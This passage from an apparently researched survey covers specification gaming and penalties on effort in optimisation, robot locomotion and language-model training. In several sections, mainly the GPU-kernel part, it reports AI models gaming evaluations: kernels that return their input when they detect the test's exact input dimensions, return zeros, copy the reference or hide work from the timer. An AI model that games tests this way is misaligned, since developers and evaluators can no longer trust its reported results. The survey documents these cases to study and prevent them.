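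Murphy's program used the same trick to better effect in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. When its position looked bad, it paused for about a thousand frames, roughly 17 seconds, until a promising sequence of moves came up by chance, then resumed and killed three monsters. The program had no explicit penalty for losing, but Murphy suggests that a paused game probably looks like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, continue to rise. Pausing is therefore much like staying in the textbook grid forever when every step gives a small reward.

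Suspiciously small solutions do sometimes work. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules. The experimenters expected to find a bug, but the solution gave the right answer in every possible case, which they could check only because the task was small. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them.

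### Designs that minimise a cost

In one GenProg project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which met the limit because a sleeping program does no computation.

Engineering design has the simplest version of this problem, because engineers often want to minimise weight, area or cost. If a designer asks for the lightest possible bridge without specifying a load, the optimal solution is no bridge at all, since that has zero weight. The designer gets a real bridge only by also specifying what it has to do.

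Peter Bentley used an evolutionary system to design tables, scoring each design on whether its top was flat, whether it stayed upright with a weight on it and whether it was light enough to carry. The system produced several workable tables, one of which has been in use for nearly two decades. If the designs had been scored only on weight, an empty design would have beaten them all.

William Punch and a group of physicists got a trivial design when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The fitness function was the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. The search returned a design with every atom at the same point, which is physically impossible but had very low energy in the model. The physicists ruled that out and tried again. The next results violated another law of physics, and the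 physicists ended the collaboration.

A faulty measurement can give a program that does far too much the same score as one that does nothing. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the simulator's memory and sometimes registered as zero, as if the brakes had never touched the plane.

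Penalties can also arise without anyone specifying them. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which the mutation rate could evolve. Researchers expected this to improve the results, but the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages that stopped mutating did better in the short run. Without mutations, the population could no longer adapt.

### GPU kernels that skip the computation

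Recent cases come from language models that write GPU kernels, small programs that run many calculations in parallel on a graphics chip. The KernelBench benchmark gives a model a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster kernel. The speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's. This measure directly penalises running time, and leaving out work is an easy way to reduce it.

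The reward that Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* shows how much then depends on the test. A kernel that fails the test earns 0. One that passes with speedup s earns

σ(1 + s − 1.8)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A kernel that matches the baseline earns about 0.55, one that is twice as fast earns 0.77, and one that is five times as fast earns 0.99. A kernel that skips the computation therefore earns nothing if the test catches it and almost the maximum if it does not. Tehrani and colleagues added automatic code analysis and a language model acting as judge to look for such kernels.

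*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on KernelBench's 250 problems. One problem asks for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test uses random numbers between 0 and 1, on which ReLU has no effect. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. It passed the test and recorded a speedup of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark.

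The prompt had shown the model how the test would generate its inputs. The kernel took the shortcut only if the input had the exact dimensions used in the test and otherwise ran a real ReLU, so changing the dimensions would not have exposed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions but made the numbers negative, and the kernel failed.

In three other problems, the right answer is always zero. One of them lowers every positive number to zero and later raises every negative number to zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros directly and recorded speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. These kernels give the right output for any input, so they count as having done the task. Zhang and colleagues blame the problems and exclude them from the benchmark.

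Another case is harder to classify. The task is to multiply a row of 32,768 numbers in order, recording the running product at each step. Within about 150 steps, the test's inputs make the product too small for the computer to represent, and it becomes zero. GPT-5.5's kernel stops there, leaves the remaining entries at zero and runs 4.3 times as fast as the reference. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack, but many programmers would call it a reasonable optimization. Once the product is zero, it stays zero unless the row later contains an infinity or an invalid value, so the result would be wrong only in those cases.

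Models can also do the easy part of a job and leave the rest. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write kernels, set tasks that required fusing several operations into one kernel. The model fused only simple operations such as ReLU and left computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, in the original PyTorch. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any answer that still used PyTorch's operations.

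Smaller models in the same project often just copied or called the reference program. *Kevin* attributes this to tasks that were too hard for the model. If every honest attempt fails, the copied answers are likely to be the only ones with a positive reward, and scoring relative to the group magnifies their advantage. For example, if one answer in a group of 16 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the single success gets an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each success when half the group succeeds. The developers switched to a more capable model, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

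Some programs do the work but keep it from being timed. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes one that starts the computation in a separate queue on the chip and returns immediately, so a simple timer stops before the chip has finished. The benchmark runs each program inside the software that serves language models, and measures how long the whole system takes to produce text and how accurate the model is. A late result then either slows the system or arrives after it was needed and causes errors.

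Skipped work explains only part of the inflated speedups on KernelBench. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard protocol to 0.88 under the stricter one, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from comparing the kernels with a faster PyTorch setting. Extra tests mattered more on single-operation problems, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed an extra one. Some of those failures came from rounding errors rather than skipped work.

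In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) tested one kernel-optimizing AI agent on 235 problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. That figure includes every way of gaming the evaluation, so the share of submissions that skipped the work may be much smaller. The benchmark also calculates the shortest time in which the chip could do each computation. A kernel that beats this limit is worth checking, because it has probably skipped some of the computation or found a mathematical shortcut.

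### How far anecdotes can be trusted

The fix described in a case report sometimes also tests what caused the problem. For example, the networks' shortcut disappeared after the researchers shuffled the food and poison, which was good evidence that the alternating order had caused it.

Case reports are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, partly because of how they are collected. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many uneventful experiments the contributors had also run. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the intended goal and the fitness function is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but they leave measuring how often surprises occur to future surveys. Their accounts do come from the original researchers, which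 makes them more reliable than stories passed around at conferences.

Longer lists do not solve this problem. Krakovna and colleagues compiled their examples of specification gaming from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. The same story can therefore appear in several lists, and a list's length depends partly on how widely its compilers asked for examples.

Striking cases are more likely to be reported, which probably distorts the picture of minimal behaviour in particular. Developers are likely to inspect a 374-fold speedup, but they may not notice a kernel that skips a tenth of its work and runs slightly faster. People retell the story of the paused Tetris game because it is funny, whereas a robot that stands still looks like an ordinary failed training run, and its developers may just change the settings and start again. Lists of anecdotes may therefore overstate how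 ingenious these failures usually are and undercount the dull ones.

Systematic counts are better evidence, but each applies to a particular set of attempts. Qi and colleagues' figure of 104 in 110 covers only patches that had already passed a test suite, so it shows how those patches passed, not how often repair tools delete code. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after the stricter tests, and confirmed only four as hacks. The count is low partly because the tests had already removed the kernels they could catch.

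## Experiments that charge for actions: robots and tool-using agents

Experiments with robots provide the clearest evidence that penalizing actions can stop a system from acting. Researchers can change only the weight of the penalty, retrain the robot and see whether it still walks. The evidence on language-model agents penalized for using tools is newer and more limited.

### Raising the penalties gradually

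Hwangbo and colleagues got ANYmal to walk by keeping the penalties small at first. They multiply every penalty, except the one for missing the commanded speed, by a factor k that starts at 0.3. After each round of training they raise k to the power 0.997, which moves it slightly closer to 1. With these settings, k reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000.

The schedule's starting value has to be low enough to keep the robot from learning to stand still, and Hwangbo and colleagues choose it by watching the first hundred rounds of training. Their robot can stand before any training because its network outputs target positions for the joints. This avoids many early falls, but training then starts from the behaviour the schedule has to prevent.

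*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared training with and without such a schedule. The robot earns a reward for matching a commanded velocity and is penalised for power use, slipping feet, jerky movement and other faults. The schedule multiplies all the penalties by a factor that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Over three runs per setting, training without the schedule was slower and more variable and ended with a lower reward. Those runs kept the penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly.

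Runs that kept the schedule but started the robot on rough ground showed the same pattern, so the size of the penalties is only part of the problem. A robot early in training probably gains less speed from each unit of effort on rough ground, which gives the same penalties a greater effect.

The reward for matching the command also rewards standing still, especially when the commanded speed is low. This reward is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. A robot that stands still collects 78% of the maximum when told to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second, but only 11% when told to walk at 1.5 metres per second.

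The trained Solo12 robot's accuracy in following velocity commands fell gradually as the power penalty rose. At a command of 1.5 metres per second, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 4 cut power consumption from 17.7 to 10.2 watts and increased the velocity error from 0.079 to 0.145 metres per second. At a weight of 20, the robot used 5.5 watts and the error was 0.275. The study counts training above a weight of 10 as a failure, but the robot trained at 20 was still moving, since a stationary robot would have had an error of 1.5 metres per second.

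### Telling a bad price from bad training

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) report figures in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that can be used to check whether the reward or the training is at fault when a robot stands still. They simulated the Minitaur, a four-legged robot, on rough ground. Its reward rose with forward speed, up to a target speed, and fell by its motors' power use times a fixed weight.

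With a penalty weight of 0.003, the robot stood still at every target speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The useful range of weights was narrow. When Bohez and colleagues removed the cap on the reward for speed, the robot again stood still with a weight of 0.003, but with a weight of 0.001 it reached the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second. None of the weights they tried gave a moderate speed.

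They also trained robots to use as little power as possible while keeping to a required speed. These robots did walk, so they can serve as the competent policy in a comparison with standing still. The table multiplies each group's average power use by the weight of 0.003 to get a power penalty. A walking robot scores its target speed minus this penalty, and a standing robot scores zero minus its own penalty.

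| Target speed (m/s) | Power, standing (W) | Power, walking (W) | Score, standing | Score, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 127 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 107 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 90 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 133 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 143 | −0.18 | 0.07 |

At 0.1 metres per second, standing scores clearly higher than this walk, which suggests that the penalty was too high for such slow movement. At 0.3 and above, walking scores higher, so training had settled on a worse policy than the robot was capable of. The scores at 0.2 are too close to show which is better, because brief dips below the target speed would lower the walking score a little. Although the robots looked the same in all five cases, the penalty needed changing in one case and the training needed changing in at least three.

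The method that produced the walking robots minimises power subject to a minimum speed, which it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier starts at its maximum, so power hardly counts until the robot exceeds the minimum speed. This works much like the schedule for ANYmal, except that the balance depends on the robot's progress instead of the number of rounds.

These robots ended up 0.01 to 0.05 metres per second above their targets. At a target of 0.5, they used 143 watts, compared with 251 under a fixed weight of 0.001, which also led to a larger overshoot. But at a target of 0.1, robots used less power under that fixed weight, 104 watts compared with 127, and fell only 0.01 short of the target.

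A system can also end up delivering no more than the required minimum. Bohez and colleagues required a simulated humanoid to earn an average reward of at least 0.9 per step for walking. It averaged 0.90 in the second half of each run, while a humanoid trained on the reward alone averaged 0.98. Walking more slowly saves effort, so training gave the robot no incentive to exceed the minimum.

### Quitting, halting and waiting

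Penalties can also teach a robot to end the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*, trained a 15-kilogram four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with this reward at each step:

3 − (speed error) − 0.37 × (energy use)

The speed error is 0 when the robot exactly matches the commanded speed and 1 when it stands still. Energy use is measured relative to the robot's weight and commanded speed. A fall ends the episode, and the 3 points are a bonus for staying up.

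In Yang and colleagues' main system, a learned policy sets the rhythm of the steps and a conventional controller moves the legs. This robot learned to walk, trot and run. Its energy figure was 0.84, so the energy penalty subtracted only about 0.3 points per step. For comparison, they trained a policy that commands the motors directly, helped by a built-in cycle of leg movements. This policy used far more energy, especially early in training, and its reward was mostly negative, so it learned to end each episode early. When they cut the energy weight from 0.37 to 0.037 to keep the reward positive, the robot slowly learned to walk, though on three legs.

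A weight of 0.37 therefore did no harm to one controller but ruined another on the same robot. At that weight, even a robot that perfectly matches the commanded speed loses more to the energy penalty than it gains from its bonus once its energy figure exceeds 8.1. Cutting the weight raised that threshold to 81, which gave a controller that still moved clumsily early in training room to improve.

A robot that stands still also gets the bonus for staying up. Yang and colleagues trained another policy without the built-in leg cycle, and it stood in place for the whole episode even at the lower weight. A standing robot gets about 2 points per step before the energy penalty, two-thirds of the maximum. They also penalised tilting and leaving a set height, which a standing robot easily avoids.

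The risk of falling can stop a robot even when energy use is not the cause. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to cross obstacles by rewarding it for matching a commanded velocity. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, it tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and never crossed. They added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The robot could then slow down for an obstacle and still earn the bonus, but not if it stopped.

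A rough calculation from their reward weights shows how the bonus affects whether trying to cross is better than halting. Without the bonus, a robot that walks perfectly earns about 5.1 points per step: 2 for its speed, 2 for turning as commanded and 1.1 for staying upright. A robot that halts when commanded to go straight ahead still earns about 3.1. If a fall forfeits all later reward, trying to cross is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 61% of the time. The bonus adds 1.5 points per step for walking, which lowers the break-even chance to about 47%.

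The finished robot crossed both stepping stones and a balance beam in 99.9% of simulated trials. Chen and colleagues tested the system with one component removed at a time, but their results table includes no version without the bonus. The evidence that the bonus stopped the halting is therefore their account of the training.

When teaching the robot to switch between walking and skills such as vaulting, they also started some episodes on the far side of the obstacle. The robot earns a reward for reaching a point there, and starting nearby lets it discover that reward without having to cross first. Halting is also sometimes the right choice. When an obstacle matches none of its skills, the trained robot goes around it or slows down, as a designer would probably want.

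Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, reduced the conflict between penalties and the task, but found that their robot delayed the task. The robot, ANYmal, had six seconds to reach a target and received the task reward only during the last second. It could stop, slow down or take a detour without losing any of that reward, provided it arrived in time. Penalties on torque, collisions and abrupt movement applied throughout.

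Training discounts later rewards, so a penalty reduces the total reward less the later it comes, and the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run. To discourage this, Rudin and colleagues penalised standing still more than half a metre from the target. They also rewarded movement in the right direction early in training and removed this reward once the robot earned half of the maximum task reward.

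The resulting robots could cross gaps of 1.2 metres at a 95% success rate, compared with 0.15 metres for robots trained to follow a commanded velocity. However, training was less stable because a late reward is harder to predict, and changing only the random numbers used in a run could make it fail.

### A robot that started walking without a schedule

Some robots get past standing still without a penalty schedule. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated A1 robot with the energy penalty at full strength throughout. By about round 500, the robot was standing still and using minimal energy. It later began to move forward, and eventually walked at the lowest target speed, trotted at the middle one and bounced at the highest. Training lasted 15,000 rounds, and would have appeared to fail if it had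 been stopped at round 500.

Their reward differs from the others in how little it pays for standing. Leaving out small penalties for sideways movement and turning, the robot earns

20 × (target speed) − 20 × (speed error) − 0.04 × (power)

A standing robot's speed error equals the target speed, so the first two terms cancel. Its joints do not move, so the measured power is also zero. Standing therefore earns nothing, whereas it earned the other A1 about two-thirds of the maximum and Solo12 most of the tracking reward at low speeds.

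The reward also rises as soon as the robot moves forward. Each extra metre per second earns 20 points until the robot reaches the target. The trained walking robot used about 31 joules per metre, so the energy used for an extra metre per second would subtract only about 1.2 points. Even a robot early in training that used ten times as much energy per metre would score higher by moving.

Exploration and training time probably helped too. Fu and colleagues kept a minimum level of randomness in the robot's actions, so it never stopped trying small movements. They also trained on 1.5 billion samples, compared with about 250 million for ANYmal and 300 million for Solo12. Each of their policies had a single target speed, while ANYmal and Solo12 had to follow varied commands, including slow ones that a robot could nearly satisfy by standing still.

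No experiment separates these explanations. The reward is the most likely one, since it gives almost no incentive to stand, but a robot with the same reward and less exploration might have stayed where it was. The penalty was useful, because when Fu and colleagues removed it, the robots tapped their feet rapidly, which wasted energy and could have burned out real motors.

### Charging language models for tool calls

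Many language-model agents can call tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, while they work on an answer. The simplest way to discourage needless calls is to penalise every call equally. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier method called OTC as an example of penalising tool use, and argue that a uniform penalty can discourage calls on questions where the model needs help.

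Their alternative, EAPO, tries to identify calls that the model could have done without. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, at least two of them with tools disabled. EAPO then multiplies the reward for each answer by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of the 16 answers that are wrong, a measure of difficulty. The number c is how many tool calls the answer makes, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that uses no tools keeps its full reward.

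Suppose β is 0.5 and a correct answer uses two more calls than c_min. That answer earns 0.53 instead of 1 if 12 of the 16 answers are correct, and 0.92 if only two are. On a maths question, a wrong answer in the proper format earns 0 however few calls it uses, so a model can't gain by giving up on a question it could solve.

Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with GRPO and other training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model. The "prompted" rows in the table show the model before this training, with tools available and instructions to use them. The score on factual questions is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

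| Model and method | Maths accuracy (%) | Calls per maths question | Factual F1 (%) | Calls per factual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, prompted | 37.0 | 0.62 | 13.0 | 1.49 |
| 3B, GRPO | 51.7 | 1.13 | 36.3 | 2.54 |
| 3B, EAPO | 55.0 | 0.97 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
| 7B, prompted | 45.5 | 0.70 | 11.2 | 2.54 |
| 7B, GRPO | 60.2 | 0.96 | 46.8 | 2.87 |
| 7B, EAPO | 63.5 | 0.99 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

On factual questions, the larger model made 28% fewer calls with EAPO than with GRPO and gave better answers. This is evidence that, at least on average, dropping those searches did no harm. On maths, the larger model made slightly more calls with EAPO, including on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, where it solved two more problems from the 2024 contest and one more from 2025. Each contest has only 30 problems, so these gains could easily be chance.

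EAPO was less successful at removing calls from easy questions. Before training, the larger model got 90.2% right without tools on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. After training with EAPO, it got 92.0% right but still made about one call per question. Many of those calls were probably unnecessary.

The improvements in accuracy do not show that the charge itself helped, because EAPO also adds the tool-free answers and changes how much the model learns from different tokens, and the main comparison does not test these changes separately. The comparison also leaves out OTC, so it does not show that a uniform charge would have suppressed useful calls. That argument is still plausible, and the mathematics of fixed penalties supports it.

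GRPO can make a small penalty as strong as a large one. Suppose a group contains eight correct answers, four with no tool calls and four with one, and each call is penalised by 0.01. The scores are 1 and 0.99, but because GRPO scales scores by their spread, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the penalty had been 0.5. Reducing the penalty therefore does not weaken the pressure against tools on questions that the model always gets right. This is harmless if the model can manage without the tool, but every answer in an all-correct group may have used it. Training then favours answers with fewer calls, and the model may first drop the calls that double-check its results.

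### Charging only for unnecessary calls

Another approach is to have a separate model judge each tool call. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spurious Tool Use* to stop agents from calling tools out of habit. They trained agents with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 maths questions, which usually benefit from Python. In some runs they added irrelevant text to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index.

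The agents learned to associate the web-index tag with searching. When Yang and colleagues added the tag to GSM8K problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. An agent can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly, so rewarding the final answer does little to discourage needless searches.

They then used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to classify each call as necessary or unnecessary. An unnecessary call loses 0.5 points, a necessary one loses nothing, and a correct answer earns 1. With this penalty, the search rate on the tagged GSM8K problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On DeepMath, a harder maths benchmark, searches fell from 22.6% to zero and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.2%.

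This is good evidence that the charge removed needless searches, because the agents in the comparison trained on the same questions with the same tag. It is weaker evidence about whether the charge also removed necessary searches, because the questions are maths problems, on which an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well. Detecting that failure requires questions that the agent can answer only by searching.

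The judge's mistakes matter because the penalty is large. Two calls labeled unnecessary cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. If one call raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, it is worth making as long as the judge mislabels it less than 80% of the time. If the same gain takes four calls, the error rate has to stay below 20%. The judge's errors therefore do the most harm on research questions that need many searches.

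Whether a tool call counts as necessary also depends on whose abilities set the standard. Yang and colleagues count a call as necessary if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and they treat calls for simple arithmetic as unnecessary. But a small model might need a calculator for a sum that a stronger model can do unaided. EAPO avoids this problem by testing the model itself without tools, although two attempts are a small sample.

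### When tool calls lose credit without a charge

Training can discourage tool calls even when the reward does not penalise them. GRPO gives every part of an answer, including the tool calls, the same advantage. If answers with more calls tend to score lower than others in the same group, the calls receive negative credit overall.

If answer i makes c_i calls and has advantage A_i, the total credit for calls is the sum of c_i × A_i. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so this total is negative exactly when the number of calls and the score are negatively correlated within the group.

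For example, suppose a model writes four answers to a question that it can't answer without searching. Two succeed after one search each, and two fail after three searches each. The successful answers have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The two searches in the successful answers receive a total credit of +2, and the six in the failed answers receive −6, for a net credit of −4. The net credit is negative even though searching was essential, because the model kept searching when it found nothing, so the failed attempts contained more calls. Some versions of GRPO give each token in a longer answer less weight, which would reduce the imbalance.

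The model may keep using the tool even when searches receive negative credit overall. Suppose the group also includes two answers that use no tool and fail. The advantages are then about +1.4 for each of the two correct answers and −0.7 for each of the four wrong ones. The total credit for searches is still negative, at about −1.4, but training also discourages answers without a search, so it favours searching once. The model could use the tool in as many answers as before but make fewer repeated attempts, some of which would have succeeded.

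Poor tool use early in training can have the same effect. Before training, the larger Qwen model in Chen and colleagues' experiments got 90.2% of GSM8K problems right without tools but only 64.6% when instructed to use them. If a group mixed both kinds of answer at those success rates, the tool-using answers would score below the group's average, and GRPO would steer the model away from tools before it had learned to use them well.

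In their results, tool use also sometimes fell under methods that do not charge for calls. On MATH, a benchmark of harder school problems, the larger model made 1.54 calls per question when prompted and 0.97 after GRPO, while its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.0%. On factual questions, its calls fell from 2.54 to 2.03 under Reinforce++, a similar method, and its F1 score rose from 11.2 to 44.9. The smaller model's calls on maths rose from 0.62 to 1.13 under GRPO.

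A drop in tool calls during training is therefore weak evidence that a penalty caused it, and performance can improve as calls fall. To establish the cause, researchers need a second run with the same data but without the penalty. To find out whether the lost calls mattered, they also need to count successful and failed calls separately, on questions that the model cannot answer without the tool.

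## Experiments that charge for length: what happens to accuracy

Several teams have trained the same reasoning model with and without a length penalty and measured the length and accuracy of its answers. Moderate shortening often reduces accuracy little or not at all. If training continues, though, accuracy can collapse within a hundred training steps, and researchers disagree about whether the penalty or the training method causes the collapse.

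### A penalty relative to the group

One common reward compares the length of each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same question. If an answer has L tokens, and the correct answers in its group have mean length m and standard deviation s, its relative length is z = (L − m)/s. A correct answer then earns

1 − α·σ(z)

and a wrong answer earns 0. Here σ is again the logistic function, and α sets the size of the penalty. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, set α to 0.2, so even a very long correct answer earns at least 0.8 and always beats a wrong one.

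A less accurate short answer can still earn more on average, despite this seemingly wide safety margin. Suppose a model can answer a question in a short style or a long one, and half of its correct answers are in each style. The short ones are then one standard deviation below the mean length and earn 0.946, while the long ones are one standard deviation above it and earn 0.854. The short style has the higher expected reward if its accuracy is more than about 90% (0.854/0.946) of the long style's. If the long style succeeds 80% of the time and the short style 73%, the short style earns 0.691 on average and the long style 0.683, so training would favour the short style even though it is seven percentage points less accurate.

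A designer might accept that loss once, but the target length falls as the group's answers get shorter. Correct answers of 4,000 and 6,000 tokens have z values of −1 and 1. When the model has learned to write 2,000 and 3,000 tokens instead, the z values and rewards are the same. Shorter correct answers earn more reward at every length, so the incentive to shorten is as strong at 300 tokens as at 6,000. If accuracy fell to 92% of its previous level five times in a row, each drop would be small enough that shortening still raised the reward, but the model would keep only 66% of its original accuracy.

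### When every answer is correct

Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, a model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct because, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, there is no failed attempt to move away from. With a length penalty, the model does learn from such a group, because the answers nearly always differ in length. GRPO turns even tiny differences in reward into full-size advantages, as it does with a small penalty for tool calls.

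Two correct answers of 500 and 502 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two of 500 and 5,000. In a group of two, dividing by the spread keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. As lengths become more alike, the advantage per token of difference grows without limit, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* overstates the problem by describing the advantages themselves as growing without limit.

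Reducing the penalty weight α does not solve this. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that when nearly every answer in a group is correct, correct answers that are longer than average get a negative advantage, however small the penalty. Training then makes many of the model's correct answers less likely.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards, but this change has its own risks. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call tools correctly and in a required format. The model trained without the division scored about as well on tool calls as the one trained with standard GRPO (29.3% against 30.2%), but it never learned the format, which the standard GRPO model followed 76% of the time.

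If all the answers in a group are equally long, the length signal disappears, and a model can get stuck at any length. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a run meant to produce 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward fell by one point for each character above or below 20. The model began filling its entire 256-token limit with random numbers, which earned close to the lowest possible reward. Because all eight answers in each group were equally long, they received equal rewards, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving. This explains why the model stayed at that length, but not why it drifted towards long outputs.

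### A penalty that ran too long

Dai and colleagues applied their penalty to Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on maths questions that it had answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts, sampling 16 answers per question. They tested it on four maths benchmarks and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

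| Benchmark | Original model | Penalty, stopped early | Penalty, continued | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 (2,370) | 95.4 (1,323) | 94.6 (250) | 95.5 (1,114) |
| GPQA | 55.6 (8,741) | 55.4 (4,930) | 53.8 (732) | 56.8 (4,872) |
| MATH-500 | 93.4 (5,577) | 94.2 (2,874) | 86.0 (507) | 96.0 (2,990) |
| AMC 2023 | 91.3 (9,452) | 92.8 (4,933) | 75.9 (874) | 94.4 (4,751) |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1 (15,326) | 71.9 (9,266) | 32.1 (2,037) | 74.4 (8,714) |
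| Mean accuracy | 81.9 | 81.9 | 68.5 | 83.4 |

The penalty first cut length to 55% of the original with no loss of mean accuracy. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps. With continued training, length fell to about 10% of the original and mean accuracy to 68.5%. Accuracy fell by 42 points on AIME 2024, the hardest maths benchmark, but by less than one point on the school problems in GSM8K, even though the model now solved them in 250 tokens instead of 2,370. Testing on GSM8K alone would have made the training look successful.

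Dai and colleagues' remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the questions in each batch by the share of the model's answers that are correct. It applies the length penalty only to the top fraction λ, set at 20%, and rewards the rest only for correctness. After as many training steps as had ruined the model under the ordinary penalty, mean accuracy was 83.4% and length was 53% of the original.

The remedy may work because it protects hard questions, as intended, or because it removes the penalty from four-fifths of the training questions, which makes the overall pressure to shorten much weaker. If the weaker pressure is the reason, GRPO-λ might only have delayed the collapse. Penalising a random fifth of the questions would help to separate the two explanations. Dai and colleagues also found that accuracy was hard to maintain when they penalised too large a share of the questions, which is consistent with both.

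### Easy questions can lose more

Qwen3-8B lost accuracy mainly on hard questions, as expected from the break-even penalty. Li and colleagues found the opposite using the same form of reward on a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They also tried truncating answers at a fixed length. The results are after 800 training steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
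|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |

The relative penalty left accuracy unchanged on AIME but greatly reduced it on the easier MATH-500. Li and colleagues attribute this to measuring length in standard deviations. A model's answers to an easy question tend to be similar in length, so a few extra tokens can amount to a standard deviation. On a hard question, lengths may vary by thousands of tokens, so the same few tokens hardly matter. In one example, the model had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote one line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

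A fixed cut-off has the reverse effect, because most answers to easy questions already fit within it. On AIME, the 4,000-token limit lowered the score by 8.5 points.

Other teams have also found large losses on easier questions. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths with the relative penalty. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 57.8%, compared with 81.4% without the penalty. AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, a difference of two problems. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, a penalty proportional to length cut a model's average GSM8K answer from 1,683 tokens to 421 and its accuracy from 81.2% to 76.1%. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, though training without the penalty raised it to 25.0%.

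Qwen3-8B may have stayed accurate on easy questions because it is larger and can solve school problems with very little reasoning. The choice of training questions may also have helped. Dai and colleagues had excluded those the model nearly always answered correctly, and they report that reasoning length collapses quickly when the training data is too easy. Developers therefore need to test a shortened model on both easy and hard questions, because accuracy can fall first on either kind.

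### Penalties that start too early

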